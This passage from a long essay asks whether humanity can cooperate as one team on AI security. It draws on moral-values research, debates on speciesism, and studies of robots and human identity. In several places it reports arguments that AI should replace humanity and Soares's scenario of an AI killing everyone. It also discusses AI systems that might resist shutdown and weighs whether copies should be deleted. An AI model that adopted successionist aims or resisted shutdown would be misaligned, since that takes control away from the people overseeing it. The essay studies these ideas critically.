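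Concern about China's government is not racist in itself. Many Chinese people have suffered from its censorship and surveillance, and an argument about who might misuse AI can refer to those facts without any theory about Chinese culture. The racial version of this concern also harms the American security it is meant to protect, because many researchers in American AI laboratories were born in China, and general suspicion would drive some of them away. It is even worse for the one-team proposal, because someone who says "humanity" but pictures the West defending itself has left out more than a billion people.

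### How far people share values

People might still agree on enough for "humanity's values" to mean something. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the prediction that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies around the world, more than 600,000 words from over 600 sources, for passages that showed whether people considered such behavior good or bad.

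Of the 962 such judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a display of dominance. Most of the seven norms appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region. Anthropologists don't record everything, so a norm missing from the texts may still have existed.

This is good evidence that very different societies approve of similar things, but weaker evidence that they would cooperate with each other. Several of the norms concern loyalty within a group. A soldier who bravely obeys his superiors and helps his own side follows three of them while fighting a war, and an engineer who works nights so that her country wins the AI race could appeal to the same three.

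The Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, showed website visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked them to decide who should die. It collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Across the world, people tended to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

Countries differed in how strong these preferences were. The 130 countries with at least 100 participants fell into three broad clusters. People in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and some countries with French influence, had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger one for saving women. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe.

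Participants chose to visit the website, and many were young, educated men, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. More importantly for AI security, the characters had no nationality. The experiment shows that people in many places would rather save five strangers than one, but it doesn't show whether they would save five foreigners over one compatriot.

### Why similar wording proves little

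Evidence about governments and institutions looks encouraging at first. Turobov reports on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The bodies had similar priorities, such as holding people accountable for algorithms, protecting data and preparing workers for change, and differed mainly in their methods. Turobov had expected a split along geopolitical lines.

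Turobov's example is transparency. The Pacific Rim economies in APEC want officials to approve the use of AI in advance. ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on common principles. Turobov thinks all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct decisions. That reading is optimistic, because a customer whose bank tells her that an AI system refused her loan still can't correct the decision unless she also has a right to appeal.

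The choice of documents also matters. *Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, describes an earlier part of the project, which covered 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024. The researchers sorted the themes with help from ChatGPT and reviewed the results by hand. Of the documents, 363 came from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the UN. This means 71% came from the OECD and NATO, and China belongs to neither. The four organizations also share many members, and Turobov notes that the G20 endorsed the OECD's AI principles, so some of the agreement may come from the same governments repeating themselves.

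Even independent documents would not reveal much about priorities, because a declaration rarely requires anyone to choose between two good things. The United States and China can both promise safety and innovation but disagree about how much innovation they would give up for safety. Negotiators often choose vague words because each side can interpret them in its own way.

"Control" is one such word. When Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, a safety researcher may think of people's ability to shut a system down, which Chinese officials presumably want too. But China's rules for generative AI also require its output to uphold "core socialist values", so a controllable system there must also avoid forbidden political opinions. The phrase "humanity's common values" is similarly ambiguous. Xi's list includes democracy and freedom, yet in a 2013 circular the Communist Party told officials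 to resist the promotion of "universal values", which it regarded as a Western threat to its leadership.

Similar words from two governments are weak evidence that they share priorities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that their priorities match. The governments would issue similar declarations 95% of the time if their priorities matched and 80% of the time if they didn't, because general words commit them to little. After reading two similar declarations, she should raise her estimate only to about 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75). If she instead saw both governments open data centers to inspection, which they would do 40% of the time if their priorities matched and 5% of the time if they didn't, she should raise her estimate from 50% to about 89% (0.40 ÷ 0.45).

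### Agreeing on a few rules for different reasons

Governments may not need the same priorities to accept the same rule. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the American philosopher Michael Walzer recalls watching television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once that they wanted the Party to stop lying and the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily, and that they were not marching for any particular theory of truth. Walzer calls this a thin morality, a few prohibitions on things like murder, torture and tyranny that recur in many cultures. Each culture also has a much thicker morality of its own, and he thinks the thin one is drawn from these thicker moralities rather than being their foundation. If the marchers had gone on to debate how to design a health system, he would have expected to disagree with some of them.

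John Rawls developed a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Citizens with different religions and philosophies can support the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. Rawls distinguishes this from a truce, which the parties keep only while neither is strong enough to break it. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because each side thinks the principles are right.

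He had the citizens of one democracy in mind, but something similar happened internationally in 1948, when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 48 votes in favor, none against and eight abstentions. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled people with opposed ideologies saying that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Agreement on the text was only a start, because many of the governments that voted for it went on to violate it.

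A rule that forbids a particular act partly answers Schmitt, because it doesn't require anyone to speak for humanity or to call a rival humanity's enemy. Parties still have to judge who has broken the rule, so it helps if the forbidden act is easy to recognize. Each party also needs its own reason to comply, preferably one that would still hold if that party pulled ahead. Some proposed rules for AI meet these conditions better than others.

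| Rule | Why different parties might accept it | Where they could still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only a person may decide to launch a nuclear weapon | Leaders want to keep command, and religious believers object to machines taking life | How far a commander may rely on advice from AI |
| Governments warn each other when an AI system spreads across borders out of control | Each wants time to protect its own networks | When to admit a failure |
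| AI companies block help with biological weapons | No government is safe from an epidemic | Whether companies may release powerful models openly |
| Nobody lets AI improve itself without a reliable way to stop it | Leaders fear a system they can't command | What counts as reliable, and who inspects |
| AI follows humanity's common values | Everyone can approve of the words | What the values are |
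| Governments don't use AI for mass surveillance of their own people | Citizens in many countries would want this | Some governments depend on such surveillance |

The nuclear rule is the best candidate. Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed it in November 2024, and the Rome Declaration demands it on moral grounds. The reasons for it also don't depend on who is ahead, since a leading power has as much to lose from an accidental launch as anyone else. Warnings about runaway AI could work for similar reasons if governments agree in advance on what should trigger a warning.

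Stopping AI from helping people make biological weapons has wide appeal, but one way to do it would be to keep the most capable models closed. That would conflict with Xi's principle of openness and with the hopes of countries that rely on free models. A limit on self-improving AI would be even harder to agree on. Both governments have reasons to want one, but a country that thought it was about to win might decide that its own safeguards were good enough, and its rival could not verify this without inspectors.

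The rule about common values fails because it only postpones the disagreement. The surveillance rule is clear enough and close to what the marchers in Prague wanted, but China's government would be unlikely to sign it. A list that every government can accept will tend to leave out protections against governments, even those their citizens agree on.

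## Whether the human species is the right boundary

Moral cosmopolitans hold that a border is a poor reason to count a stranger's suffering for less. Some critics ask why species is a better reason. If it isn't, loyalty to "one human team" could be a kind of nationalism that discounts the suffering of animals, and perhaps of some AI systems, as nationalists discount that of foreigners.

### The charge of speciesism

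The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made this criticism famous. In *Ethics across species boundary*, he describes speciesism as a bias toward our own species and against others. He argues that every sentient being, meaning every being that can suffer or enjoy its life, has interests, and that we should give those interests equal consideration, whoever has them. On his view, we shouldn't count a pig's pain for less than an equal pain in a person just because the pig isn't human.

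In *All Animals are Equal*, Singer presents equal consideration of animals' interests as an extension of the equality that most people already accept among humans. It doesn't require equal treatment, since a pig has no use for a vote. Singer also thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal, because most humans are self-aware, rational and able to see themselves as continuing through time. But these are traits of individuals and don't match the species boundary exactly, since newborn babies lack some of them and a machine might one day have them.

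Singer's principle counts the interests of other beings without weakening anyone's duties to foreigners. A Kenyan farmer's interests still count as much as an American's. The interests of an AI system that could feel pain would also count, even if it had no human body.

### Williams's reply

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the species in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death. He thinks human beings are simply "more important to us", and he finds that unsurprising. Critics often suppose that this loyalty rests on a belief that humans have special importance in the universe, but Williams thinks nothing is important to the universe.

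Williams also denies that the preference for human beings works like racism or sexism. When racists and sexists had to defend themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they excluded. But when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent they are, because "It's a human being" is already a reason. Williams adds that Singer's criteria face the same challenge as his own. He argues that if self-awareness matters because we value it, being human can matter for the same reason.

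Many utilitarians appeal to an imaginary observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thinks this would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who truly acted on it would destroy the planet to end the pain. Singer replied that a fair observer would also take on everyone's happiness, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to choose destruction. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams by arguing that no sane person who felt so much pain would find much consolation in the pleasure. That may be right, but people don't need to feel every death to count deaths fairly. A health official can divide vaccines between two cities and give every resident equal weight without grieving for each of them.

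Williams ends with a story about benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much pride in one's species or culture causes conflict, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of this pride and some other peculiarities. Some people resist under the banner "Defend humanity", while others collaborate because they think the aliens are right.

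Williams then considers a harder case, in which these fair-minded aliens conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who have renounced all special loyalty to their species might have to agree, and might dismiss their own reluctance as another prejudice. He thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

Grau quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity, but he accepted the conclusion if one did. The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu comes close to the same view, saying we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line", although he thinks self-interest could justify a person fighting back.

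### Whether this justifies loyalty or only describes it

Williams shows that loyalty to the species is a coherent motive that people already act on, but he does much less to show that they should act on it. He accepts that people can argue about the merits of any group loyalty, and that such loyalties often come with lies and violence. A set of course notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, asks why partiality toward our species would need no justification when partiality toward a race, a sex or a nation does.

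Williams's argument allows for loyalty to humanity but gives no reason to put it above loyalty to a country, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the argument to support the one-team proposal. An American nationalist can also say that Americans are "more important to us", and can ask supporters of an AI treaty which side they are on. Williams compares the human resisters to Basques defending their culture against a larger group.

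His story about the aliens also depends less on species than it seems to. Suppose the managers were human officials from a foreign country, just as kind and competent, and they planned to erase another people's culture painlessly. Most of us would object just as strongly, because nobody had asked those people. The argument from consent is based on the same objection to AI companies, and the objection would also apply if humans did this to aliens.

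Loyalty to the species could make a difference if a lifeboat had one place left and two strangers were in the water, a human and an alien, equally intelligent and equally afraid. The rescuer could choose the human because she is human on Williams's view, but not on Singer's. Few decisions about AI security are like this one. People can refuse to let machines rule or kill them without claiming that a machine's life could never be worth as much as theirs.

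### Who counts as "us"

The object of this loyalty is also unclear. Savulescu objects that a species is defined by genes and interbreeding, which have no moral significance. He expects that we would hardly mind if we discovered that half the population was made of silicon instead of carbon. Grau agrees about this case but thinks it only shows that people never cared about the biological definition, and that they care instead about an everyday idea of humanity, which would include the silicon neighbors. That answers Savulescu, but it also means that being made of silicon wouldn't necessarily exclude an AI from humanity.

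Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, finds a similar uncertainty in writing about human extinction. Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we bring into existence. The philosopher Hilary Greaves says that our descendants evolving into a different species would not in itself be cause for concern. But no AI could be one of us if each of us is essentially a living human organism, though some AI systems perhaps could be if each of us is essentially a mind. Sauchelli concludes that these writers need a definition of humanity broad enough to include our descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI. Otherwise, a future in which only machines survived might not count as our extinction.

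### The case for a worthy successor

Some people would welcome AI taking humanity's place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When a former congressman said he wanted AI to remain a tool, the organizer, Dan Faggella, told him that most people in the room disagreed.

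Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI could spread it much further and create forms of bliss and moral value we can't imagine, we should let it. He sees no reason to tie our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes". Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid AI development, trusts the universe's drive toward greater intelligence. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds.

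In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an essay about AI, the researcher Paul Christiano sketches a gentler version, which he associates with the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In this view, humans would prefer a future that reflects human values, but they shouldn't sacrifice an enormous amount for it or keep AI systems as slaves forever; our ancestors let their values give way to ours, sometimes unwillingly, and we have benefited.

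The Pro-Human AI Declaration rejects any replacement of humanity, but even someone who shares Faggella's hopes for AI could object to his conclusion. The eight billion people alive today want to go on living, and equal consideration of interests includes theirs. Successors also wouldn't need the whole universe. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so successors that left humans the Sun would give up at most one hundred-billionth of the galaxy's stars. Someone who wanted to maximize bliss might object even to that, but would have to be extraordinarily sure of being right.

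The comparison with our ancestors is weaker than it looks. Parents usually live out their lives, and they help shape the children who take over from them. An AI that displaced people against their will would be more like a conqueror than an heir. Merging with machines raises a problem of consent too, since a biologist at the symposium expected only a select group of people to make it through the change.

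Vox objects that value is always value to someone, much as Williams argued, and doesn't come from a cosmic vantage point. This is a good reply to Verdon, because a trend in the universe isn't a reason to help it along. It is a weaker reply to Faggella, who could say that the successors' lives would be valuable to the successors themselves. His argument still depends on the successors having experiences, which great intelligence doesn't guarantee.

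### Another meaning of "cosmopolitan values"

Writers on AI alignment sometimes use "cosmopolitan values" for concern about all minds, human or not. This is broader than moral cosmopolitanism, which is about human beings. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Nate Soares writes that he has these broader values and would consider it a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and enjoyed themselves in ways he could barely understand. But he doesn't expect AIs to share this concern unless people work out how to give it to them.

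In one of Soares's parables, humans meet the drones of an alien ant queen, who would like to kill them and use their resources. The humans ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. "No," the drones reply, "that's a you thing". Soares argues that concern for everyone is still a human value, even though it is about others, and that humans can't count on other minds to share it just because humans admire it.

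In another of Soares's scenarios, an engineer takes comfort in the thought that an AI's goals will be complex. The AI then kills everyone on Earth, along with young civilizations around other stars, and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that have no audience. The AI itself has no feelings. Soares considers such a universe worthless, however complex it is. This challenges the successor view more seriously than an appeal to human loyalty does, because Soares accepts that view's ideal and doubts only that AI will live up to it.

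Soares says he is mostly stating his position, not arguing for it. *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay on the same theme, offers one reason to take his position seriously. People are good at spotting partners who only pretend to care about them, so partners who really care tend to do better. An AI that developed in other circumstances might never have been under that pressure to care.

Christiano disagrees about how indifferent AI is likely to be. Humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. An AI that cared about us even that much might leave us alone, since it would have to give up very little to spare us. One paraphrase of his argument in the discussion starts with a 50% chance that another kind of mind would share this trait, because the only minds we have observed do. Facts about how humans developed might reduce that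 to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

Our own treatment of animals isn't very reassuring. One commenter likes chickens and wishes them well, but wouldn't mind a future without any. Another possibility is that an AI would care about us but "help" us in ways we hated. Christiano answers that ordinary kindness involves asking those you help what they want. Even so, he thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and says we should strongly avoid one. Soares disagrees with him about how bad the odds are, but agrees that we shouldn't take the risk.

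People who hope for a worthy successor have their own reason for restraint. Intelligent life could last for billions of years, so waiting fifty years to find out whether AI systems are conscious, and what they care about, would sacrifice almost nothing by comparison. Handing the world to the puppet-show AI would be irreversible. A successionist who takes Soares seriously could therefore support the same slowdown as Team Human.

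### Caring about AI without surrendering to it

The view that some AI systems or animals may deserve moral concern is much more modest than the view that AI should replace us. People who want to protect dogs from cruelty don't usually want dogs to have power over humans. In the same way, someone could think it wrong to make an AI suffer and still want people to control what it does.

Some writers combine concern for AI with an appeal for human unity. In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, Li and Wu of Tsinghua University propose that all nations set aside their differences because AI amounts to a new species. They want countries to agree on a constitution that would fix the basic character of AI systems and ban the riskiest kinds. Humans and AI would also negotiate as equals at a regular convention.

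Li and Wu assert that any entity that acts on its own objectives has subjective awareness, and that AI is therefore already conscious. They offer no evidence for this definition, which might make a chess program conscious. The convention would also have a problem Schmitt would have recognized, since any companies or governments that decide what AI systems want could train the delegates who claim to speak for AI.

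Governments can cooperate on security without first settling whether only humans matter. Villagers can organize a fire brigade to protect their own homes without believing that the next village's homes are worthless. Likewise, a common interest in safety explains why people cooperate and leaves open what they owe to other beings. In some cases, though, protecting people could seriously harm those beings.

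| What people's safety might require | What it might do to others |
|---|---|
| Shutting down an AI system that is out of control | End the life of a being that wants to continue |
| Testing a system with threats and false information | Cause real fear or distress |
| Cutting a system off from other computers | Imprison a being that has done nothing wrong |
| Training a system to want what its owners want | Create a servant who can't object |
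| Testing vaccines against an engineered disease | Make animals suffer and die |

Shutdown is the hardest of the AI cases because it may be too urgent to find out first whether the system is sentient. Equal moral worth for the system wouldn't rule out shutdown. Police may use force against a man who endangers a crowd, even though his life matters as much as anyone else's and even if he is ill and not to blame.

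The number of copies could still change the decision. Suppose, with invented odds, that there is a 10% chance that a system is sentient, and that if it is, deleting one running copy is as bad as killing a person. Suppose also that leaving the system running carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth, or 830,000 expected deaths. If there are 1,000 copies, deleting them all is equivalent to 100 expected deaths, so officials should clearly do it. If there are ten million copies, deleting them is equivalent to one million expected deaths, and an official who gave humans and AI equal weight would leave them running. That conclusion depends on counting every copy as a separate individual, which philosophers could reasonably dispute.

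Officials could avoid much of this conflict by stopping the copies without destroying them. If pausing a copy and saving its files does only 1% of the harm of deleting it, stopping all ten million does as much harm as 10,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the 830,000 on the other side. To reduce the conflict earlier, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes in an interview with Robert Wiblin that developers make AI systems very averse to risk, pay them for their work, and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A system that trusted a promise to restart it later might have less reason to resist being switched off.

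Rival governments would need to agree, before an emergency, on rules for stopping AI systems that might be sentient. Otherwise, one government could cite its AI's possible suffering as an excuse to keep a dangerous system running, and the other could not disprove the claim. They could agree that possible sentience affects how they stop a system but not whether they stop it. They would also have to guard the stopped system's saved files, since anyone who stole them could start it again.

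## Whether AI makes people identify with humanity, and what that changes

Governments could agree on rules for stopping a dangerous AI system without a sense of shared identity. Supporters of a shared human identity expect such rules to hold better if people also feel that they belong together. This requires that danger from AI makes people identify more with humanity, that identifying with humanity makes them give something up for people in other countries, and that their governments act accordingly. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these steps, mostly in studies involving robots, small sums of money and strangers on the internet.

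### The boys at Robbers Cave

The best-known evidence that a common problem can reconcile enemies comes from a summer camp. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif brought 22 boys of about eleven to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They came from similar homes and did not know each other. Sherif divided them into two groups, which spent the first week apart and named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. Then his researchers, posing as camp staff, announced a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

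Shared meals and film shows led to insults and food fights. Relations improved only when the staff arranged problems that everyone had to work on together. The boys searched for the fault when the camp's water supply failed, pooled their money to rent a film, and pulled on a rope to start a truck that was supposed to fetch their food. Sherif called these superordinate goals, which rival groups all want and none can reach alone. By the end, many more boys had friends in the other group, and most wanted to go home on the same bus.

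Sherif had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from time or boredom with fighting. His staff also created much of the hostility that they later reduced. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes a camp that Sherif abandoned in 1953. The boys had made friends before he divided them, and when the staff played tricks to set them against each other, they began to suspect the adults. At Robbers Cave, he kept the groups apart from the start.

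At another camp, in 1949, Sherif had tried giving two hostile groups a common enemy. They played softball together against an outside team and got on better for a while. He disliked this method because it unites some people by starting a larger conflict with others. A rogue AI could have the same effect if people blamed the country that built it.

Moving the truck was also an easier problem than cooperating on AI. The boys could all see who was pulling, they got their lunch within minutes, and neither cabin could use the truck to dominate the other. Two governments that want to avoid losing control of AI also have a superordinate goal, but each might gain by secretly ceasing to cooperate.

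### Seeing two groups as one

Sherif showed that working together can reduce hostility but did not establish what changes in how people think. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed an explanation, the common ingroup identity model. People favor members of their own group even when a coin toss has decided who belongs to it. Gaertner and Dovidio predicted that if people come to see their own group and a rival group as one larger group, they will extend some of this favoritism to their former rivals.

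In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner, Dovidio and their colleagues had students form groups of three and then brought pairs of groups together. Some pairs mixed their seats and took a single name, while others sat apart and kept their own names. Students in the merged groups showed less bias, mainly because they liked the members of the other group more.

Humanity is the largest group people can identify with, and it normally has no outside group to contrast itself with. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) suggests that robots could become that outside group. Christians and Muslims, for example, have different beliefs, but they have a great deal in common compared with a machine.

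People can also feel that a larger identity threatens a smaller one. Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg found in 2000 that science and humanities students showed more bias when they thought of themselves only as members of their university than when they also kept their own faculty in mind. An appeal to humanity may therefore work better if people can still think of themselves as American or Chinese.

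### Six studies with robots

Jackson and colleagues tested their idea in six studies of Americans, most of whom they recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. They report 3,312 participants in total, but the samples they describe add up to 3,022.

| Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | Asked people how anxious robots and various human groups made them | Those more anxious about robots were less prejudiced (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
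| 323 | Gave people an article saying that robots were taking over jobs, or one calling this a myth | Slightly less prejudice after the first article |
| 599 | Asked people to judge other human groups as doctors, politicians or in-laws, and half of them to judge a robot too | Those who also judged a robot rated the human groups 7.7 points higher out of 100 |
| 729 | Asked people to share out bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robot members | The gap between white and Black workers was $4.67 without robots and $1.29 with them, on an average bonus of $100 |
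| 583 | Asked people to write about robot workers, a time they felt anxious, or their breakfast | Those who wrote about robots identified with one more group out of twelve, but were no less prejudiced overall |
| 607 | Told some people that robots might soon take jobs, marry humans and run for office | They felt closer to humanity and rated other groups 5.2 points higher out of 100 |

Across the studies, the average effect on prejudice was *d* = 0.26, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked at random one person who had been thinking about robots and one who had not, the first would be less prejudiced about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect did not differ significantly with income or politics, and in the last study it was similar for white, Black and Hispanic participants.

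Some of the results have simpler explanations than a new feeling of unity. A participant who has just imagined a robot marrying her daughter may give a Muslim son-in-law a higher score by comparison. In the last study, the text about robots also included an instruction to "consider how you might feel about other humans", from which participants could infer the expected answer. The correlations in the first study are harder to interpret because the researchers subtracted each person's average answer before running their regressions. This corrects for people who give high scores to everything, but it can also make two unrelated fears appear negatively correlated.

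The essay study fits the theory least well. Writing about robots made people identify with more groups, and people who identified with more groups were less prejudiced, but writing the essay had no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues suspect that their new measure of identity, in which participants dragged groups into boxes, distracted people from the essay. They got a clearer result with a simpler scale.

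Their evidence from outside the laboratory suggests the opposite. Across 37 countries over 42 years, they found that prejudice grew more in the countries that automated fastest, which weren't necessarily the most automated. Rising unemployment explained part of this. Countries differ in many other ways, so automation may not be the cause, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that people who lose their jobs to machines will feel closer to foreigners.

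### Using AI and understanding it

AI might make people think about what humans have in common because robots compete with them for jobs, or simply because AI seems a little like us. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, surveyed three samples of Chinese adults, with 806, 886 and 981 people, and a fourth of 90 Chinese and 87 Americans. They distinguished exposure to AI (how often people used simple AI products) from experience, which required some understanding of how AI works.

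In the first sample, people with more experience identified more with humanity (a correlation of 0.30), while exposure made no significant difference. Wang and Peng think that people who understand AI are more likely to see it as humanlike and close to human ability, and so as a group to compare humans with. In the third sample, the link with experience remained after controlling for education, age, travel abroad and fear of losing jobs to AI. That fear was also independently linked to identification with humanity, about as strongly as experience was.

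We can't tell from the surveys whether AI caused any of this. People who work with AI may read more foreign research or have more foreign colleagues. Also, the score in the three Chinese samples was a person's identification with all humans minus their identification with the Chinese, so someone could score higher just by feeling less attached to China, without feeling any closer to foreigners. The fourth survey avoided this by measuring identification with all humans without subtracting anything, and the correlation was 0.36 among the Chinese and 0.71 among the Americans.

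Wang and Peng made that change because of COVID-19. They had measured how strongly 137 Chinese people identified with their nation and with humanity in January 2020, then measured 182 others in June, after the outbreak. National identity was clearly stronger in the second group (averaging 41.4 against 37.9), but identification with humanity was not detectably different. The virus was a nonhuman threat to the whole species, yet people drew closer to their nation, perhaps because they depended on their own government for lockdowns and hospitals and saw other countries mostly as sources of infection or competitors for masks. People would probably turn to their own governments in an AI emergency too.

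### When fear makes people less generous

*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports eight studies suggesting that seeing robots as a threat does not unite people. Two use large European surveys, one is a smaller survey, and five are experiments with 1,371 participants in total.

The largest sample, 27,901 people in 28 countries, can't show whether people who fear robots give less than others in their country. The researchers compared how threatening people found robots with an index of donations and helping that has only one value for each country. Their other European survey, of 26,751 people, asked individuals whether they supported humanitarian aid. Those who felt more threatened by robots were a little less supportive (a correlation of −0.15), and the difference remained when the researchers compared people within the same country.

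The experiments are better evidence of cause. Xu and colleagues used videos, writing tasks and news pages to make robots seem more or less threatening. People who felt more threatened were less willing to help others, and in three of the studies this effect seemed to work through anxiety about the group's future. In the final experiment, 161 people could write letters of encouragement to someone in need, and the threat reduced this help too.

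The most important experiment for the one-team proposal is by Xu and colleagues, who adapted the news pages that Jackson's team had used and asked 400 people about helping either members of their own group or outsiders. The threat made people less willing to help outsiders but did not change their willingness to help their own group. A shared human identity should have narrowed the gap between the two.

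### What could explain both findings

People may become less prejudiced and less helpful at the same time. Jackson's participants mostly rated how they felt about other groups, which required no sacrifice, while Xu's considered helping someone. An American worried about robots could accept immigrants as neighbors and still keep his money in case he loses his job. This would fit most of the results, but it would disappoint anyone who hopes that shared identity will lead to sacrifice. It doesn't explain the bonuses in Jackson's imaginary community as well, though those participants were dividing someone else's money.

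The kind of threat probably matters too. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people unite when they picture robots as a separate group, like humanoids on a factory floor, and compete when they picture automation as an economic change, like self-checkout machines. People who think there will soon be fewer jobs see immigrants more as rivals. Miao and colleagues reported in 2023 that the effect of a common threat on cooperation between groups depends on how scarce people think resources are.

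When a company replaces half its drivers with software, the other half keep their jobs, and drivers in another country may gain. If humans lost control of AI, nobody would benefit in this way. The case for human unity might therefore be stronger for loss of control than for automation. But Jackson and Xu studied robots as workers or as a general threat, and neither asked people to restrain their own country's AI.

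These dangers may also arrive together. The companies that warn about losing control of AI also sell systems that can do office work. Someone who hears in the same week that AI could kill everyone and that it will take her job has reasons both to unite with foreigners and to compete with them.

### Three envelopes

If AI did make people identify more with humanity, the next question is whether people who feel this way treat strangers abroad any better. Economists have tested this using games with real money. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, analyzed one such game that about 1,100 adults played in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran.

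In the version with foreigners, each participant had ten tokens, worth about 50 cents each, and three envelopes. She kept whatever she put in the Personal envelope. The researchers doubled the tokens in the Local envelope and divided them among four people from her area. They tripled those in the World envelope and divided them among twelve people: the same four, and four from each of two other countries. Economists call this a nested public goods game, because the smaller group is part of the larger one.

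The rules produce these payoffs:

| What the players do with their ten tokens | What one participant receives |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps them | 10 |
| Everyone puts them in the Local envelope | 20 |
| Everyone puts them in the World envelope | 30 |
| She gives hers to the World and everyone else keeps theirs | 2.5 |
| She keeps hers and everyone else gives to the World | 37.5 |

The players do best as a group if they all give to the World, but each player earns more by keeping her own tokens, whatever the others do. In *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2018) explain that each token given to the World loses the giver three quarters of a token and gains each of the other eleven players a quarter. A player who valued a token for someone else at a little over a quarter of a token for herself would therefore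 give everything (0.75 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 0.27).

After the games, participants said how attached they felt to their community, their country and "the world as a whole". In all six countries, they felt least attached to the world on average. But those with the strongest possible attachment to the world put 1.77 more tokens in the World envelope than those with the weakest. They also gave 1.34 more tokens to local people in a separate game, and 1.28 more in a game that replaced the World envelope with a national one.

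These differences suggest that people can identify with humanity without neglecting their own country. The game gives no support to critics of cosmopolitanism, who often worry that someone who loves everyone will do less for the people nearby. By contrast, people who felt more attached to their country gave no more to the national envelope, once Grimalda and colleagues controlled for their other attachments.

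The pattern varied across countries, partly because each had only about 200 participants. The link between global identity and giving to the World was strongest in Iran and not detectable in Russia. Americans with a stronger global identity gave more to the World but not detectably more to their own country or area.

People who identified with the world also expected others to give more, and this expectation accounts for about 40% of the link between their identification and their own giving to the World. Their optimism was partly wrong, because they predicted foreigners' gifts less accurately than other participants did. In an assurance game, such optimism can help both sides cooperate, but it can leave a trusting country exposed if its rival is racing in secret.

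Grimalda and colleagues didn't tell players which countries the foreigners they were helping came from, to keep stereotypes out of the results. That makes sense if the aim is to measure concern for humanity in general, but an American official always knows that the other side is China. Some people who would happily give to "the world" might not give to a rival's citizens, let alone its government.

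### Whether the feeling causes the giving

The researchers measured global identity in this game but did not change it. Generous people may give more and also say warmer things about the world. Participants also answered the identity questions after playing, so some may have described themselves as citizens of the world because they had just been generous to people around the world.

Psychologists have tried to strengthen people's identification with humanity. In the experiment in *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?*, participants looked at an image of the Earth and wrote about what it means to be human. Afterward they scored higher on some questions about identifying with humanity, so a short exercise can change what people say. The paper calls this finding more encouraging than the others. It also distinguishes feeling close to humanity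 from caring about people and wanting to help them, and cites research in which the two affect behavior differently. People didn't donate more when Grimalda's team reminded them of the global side of the pandemic.

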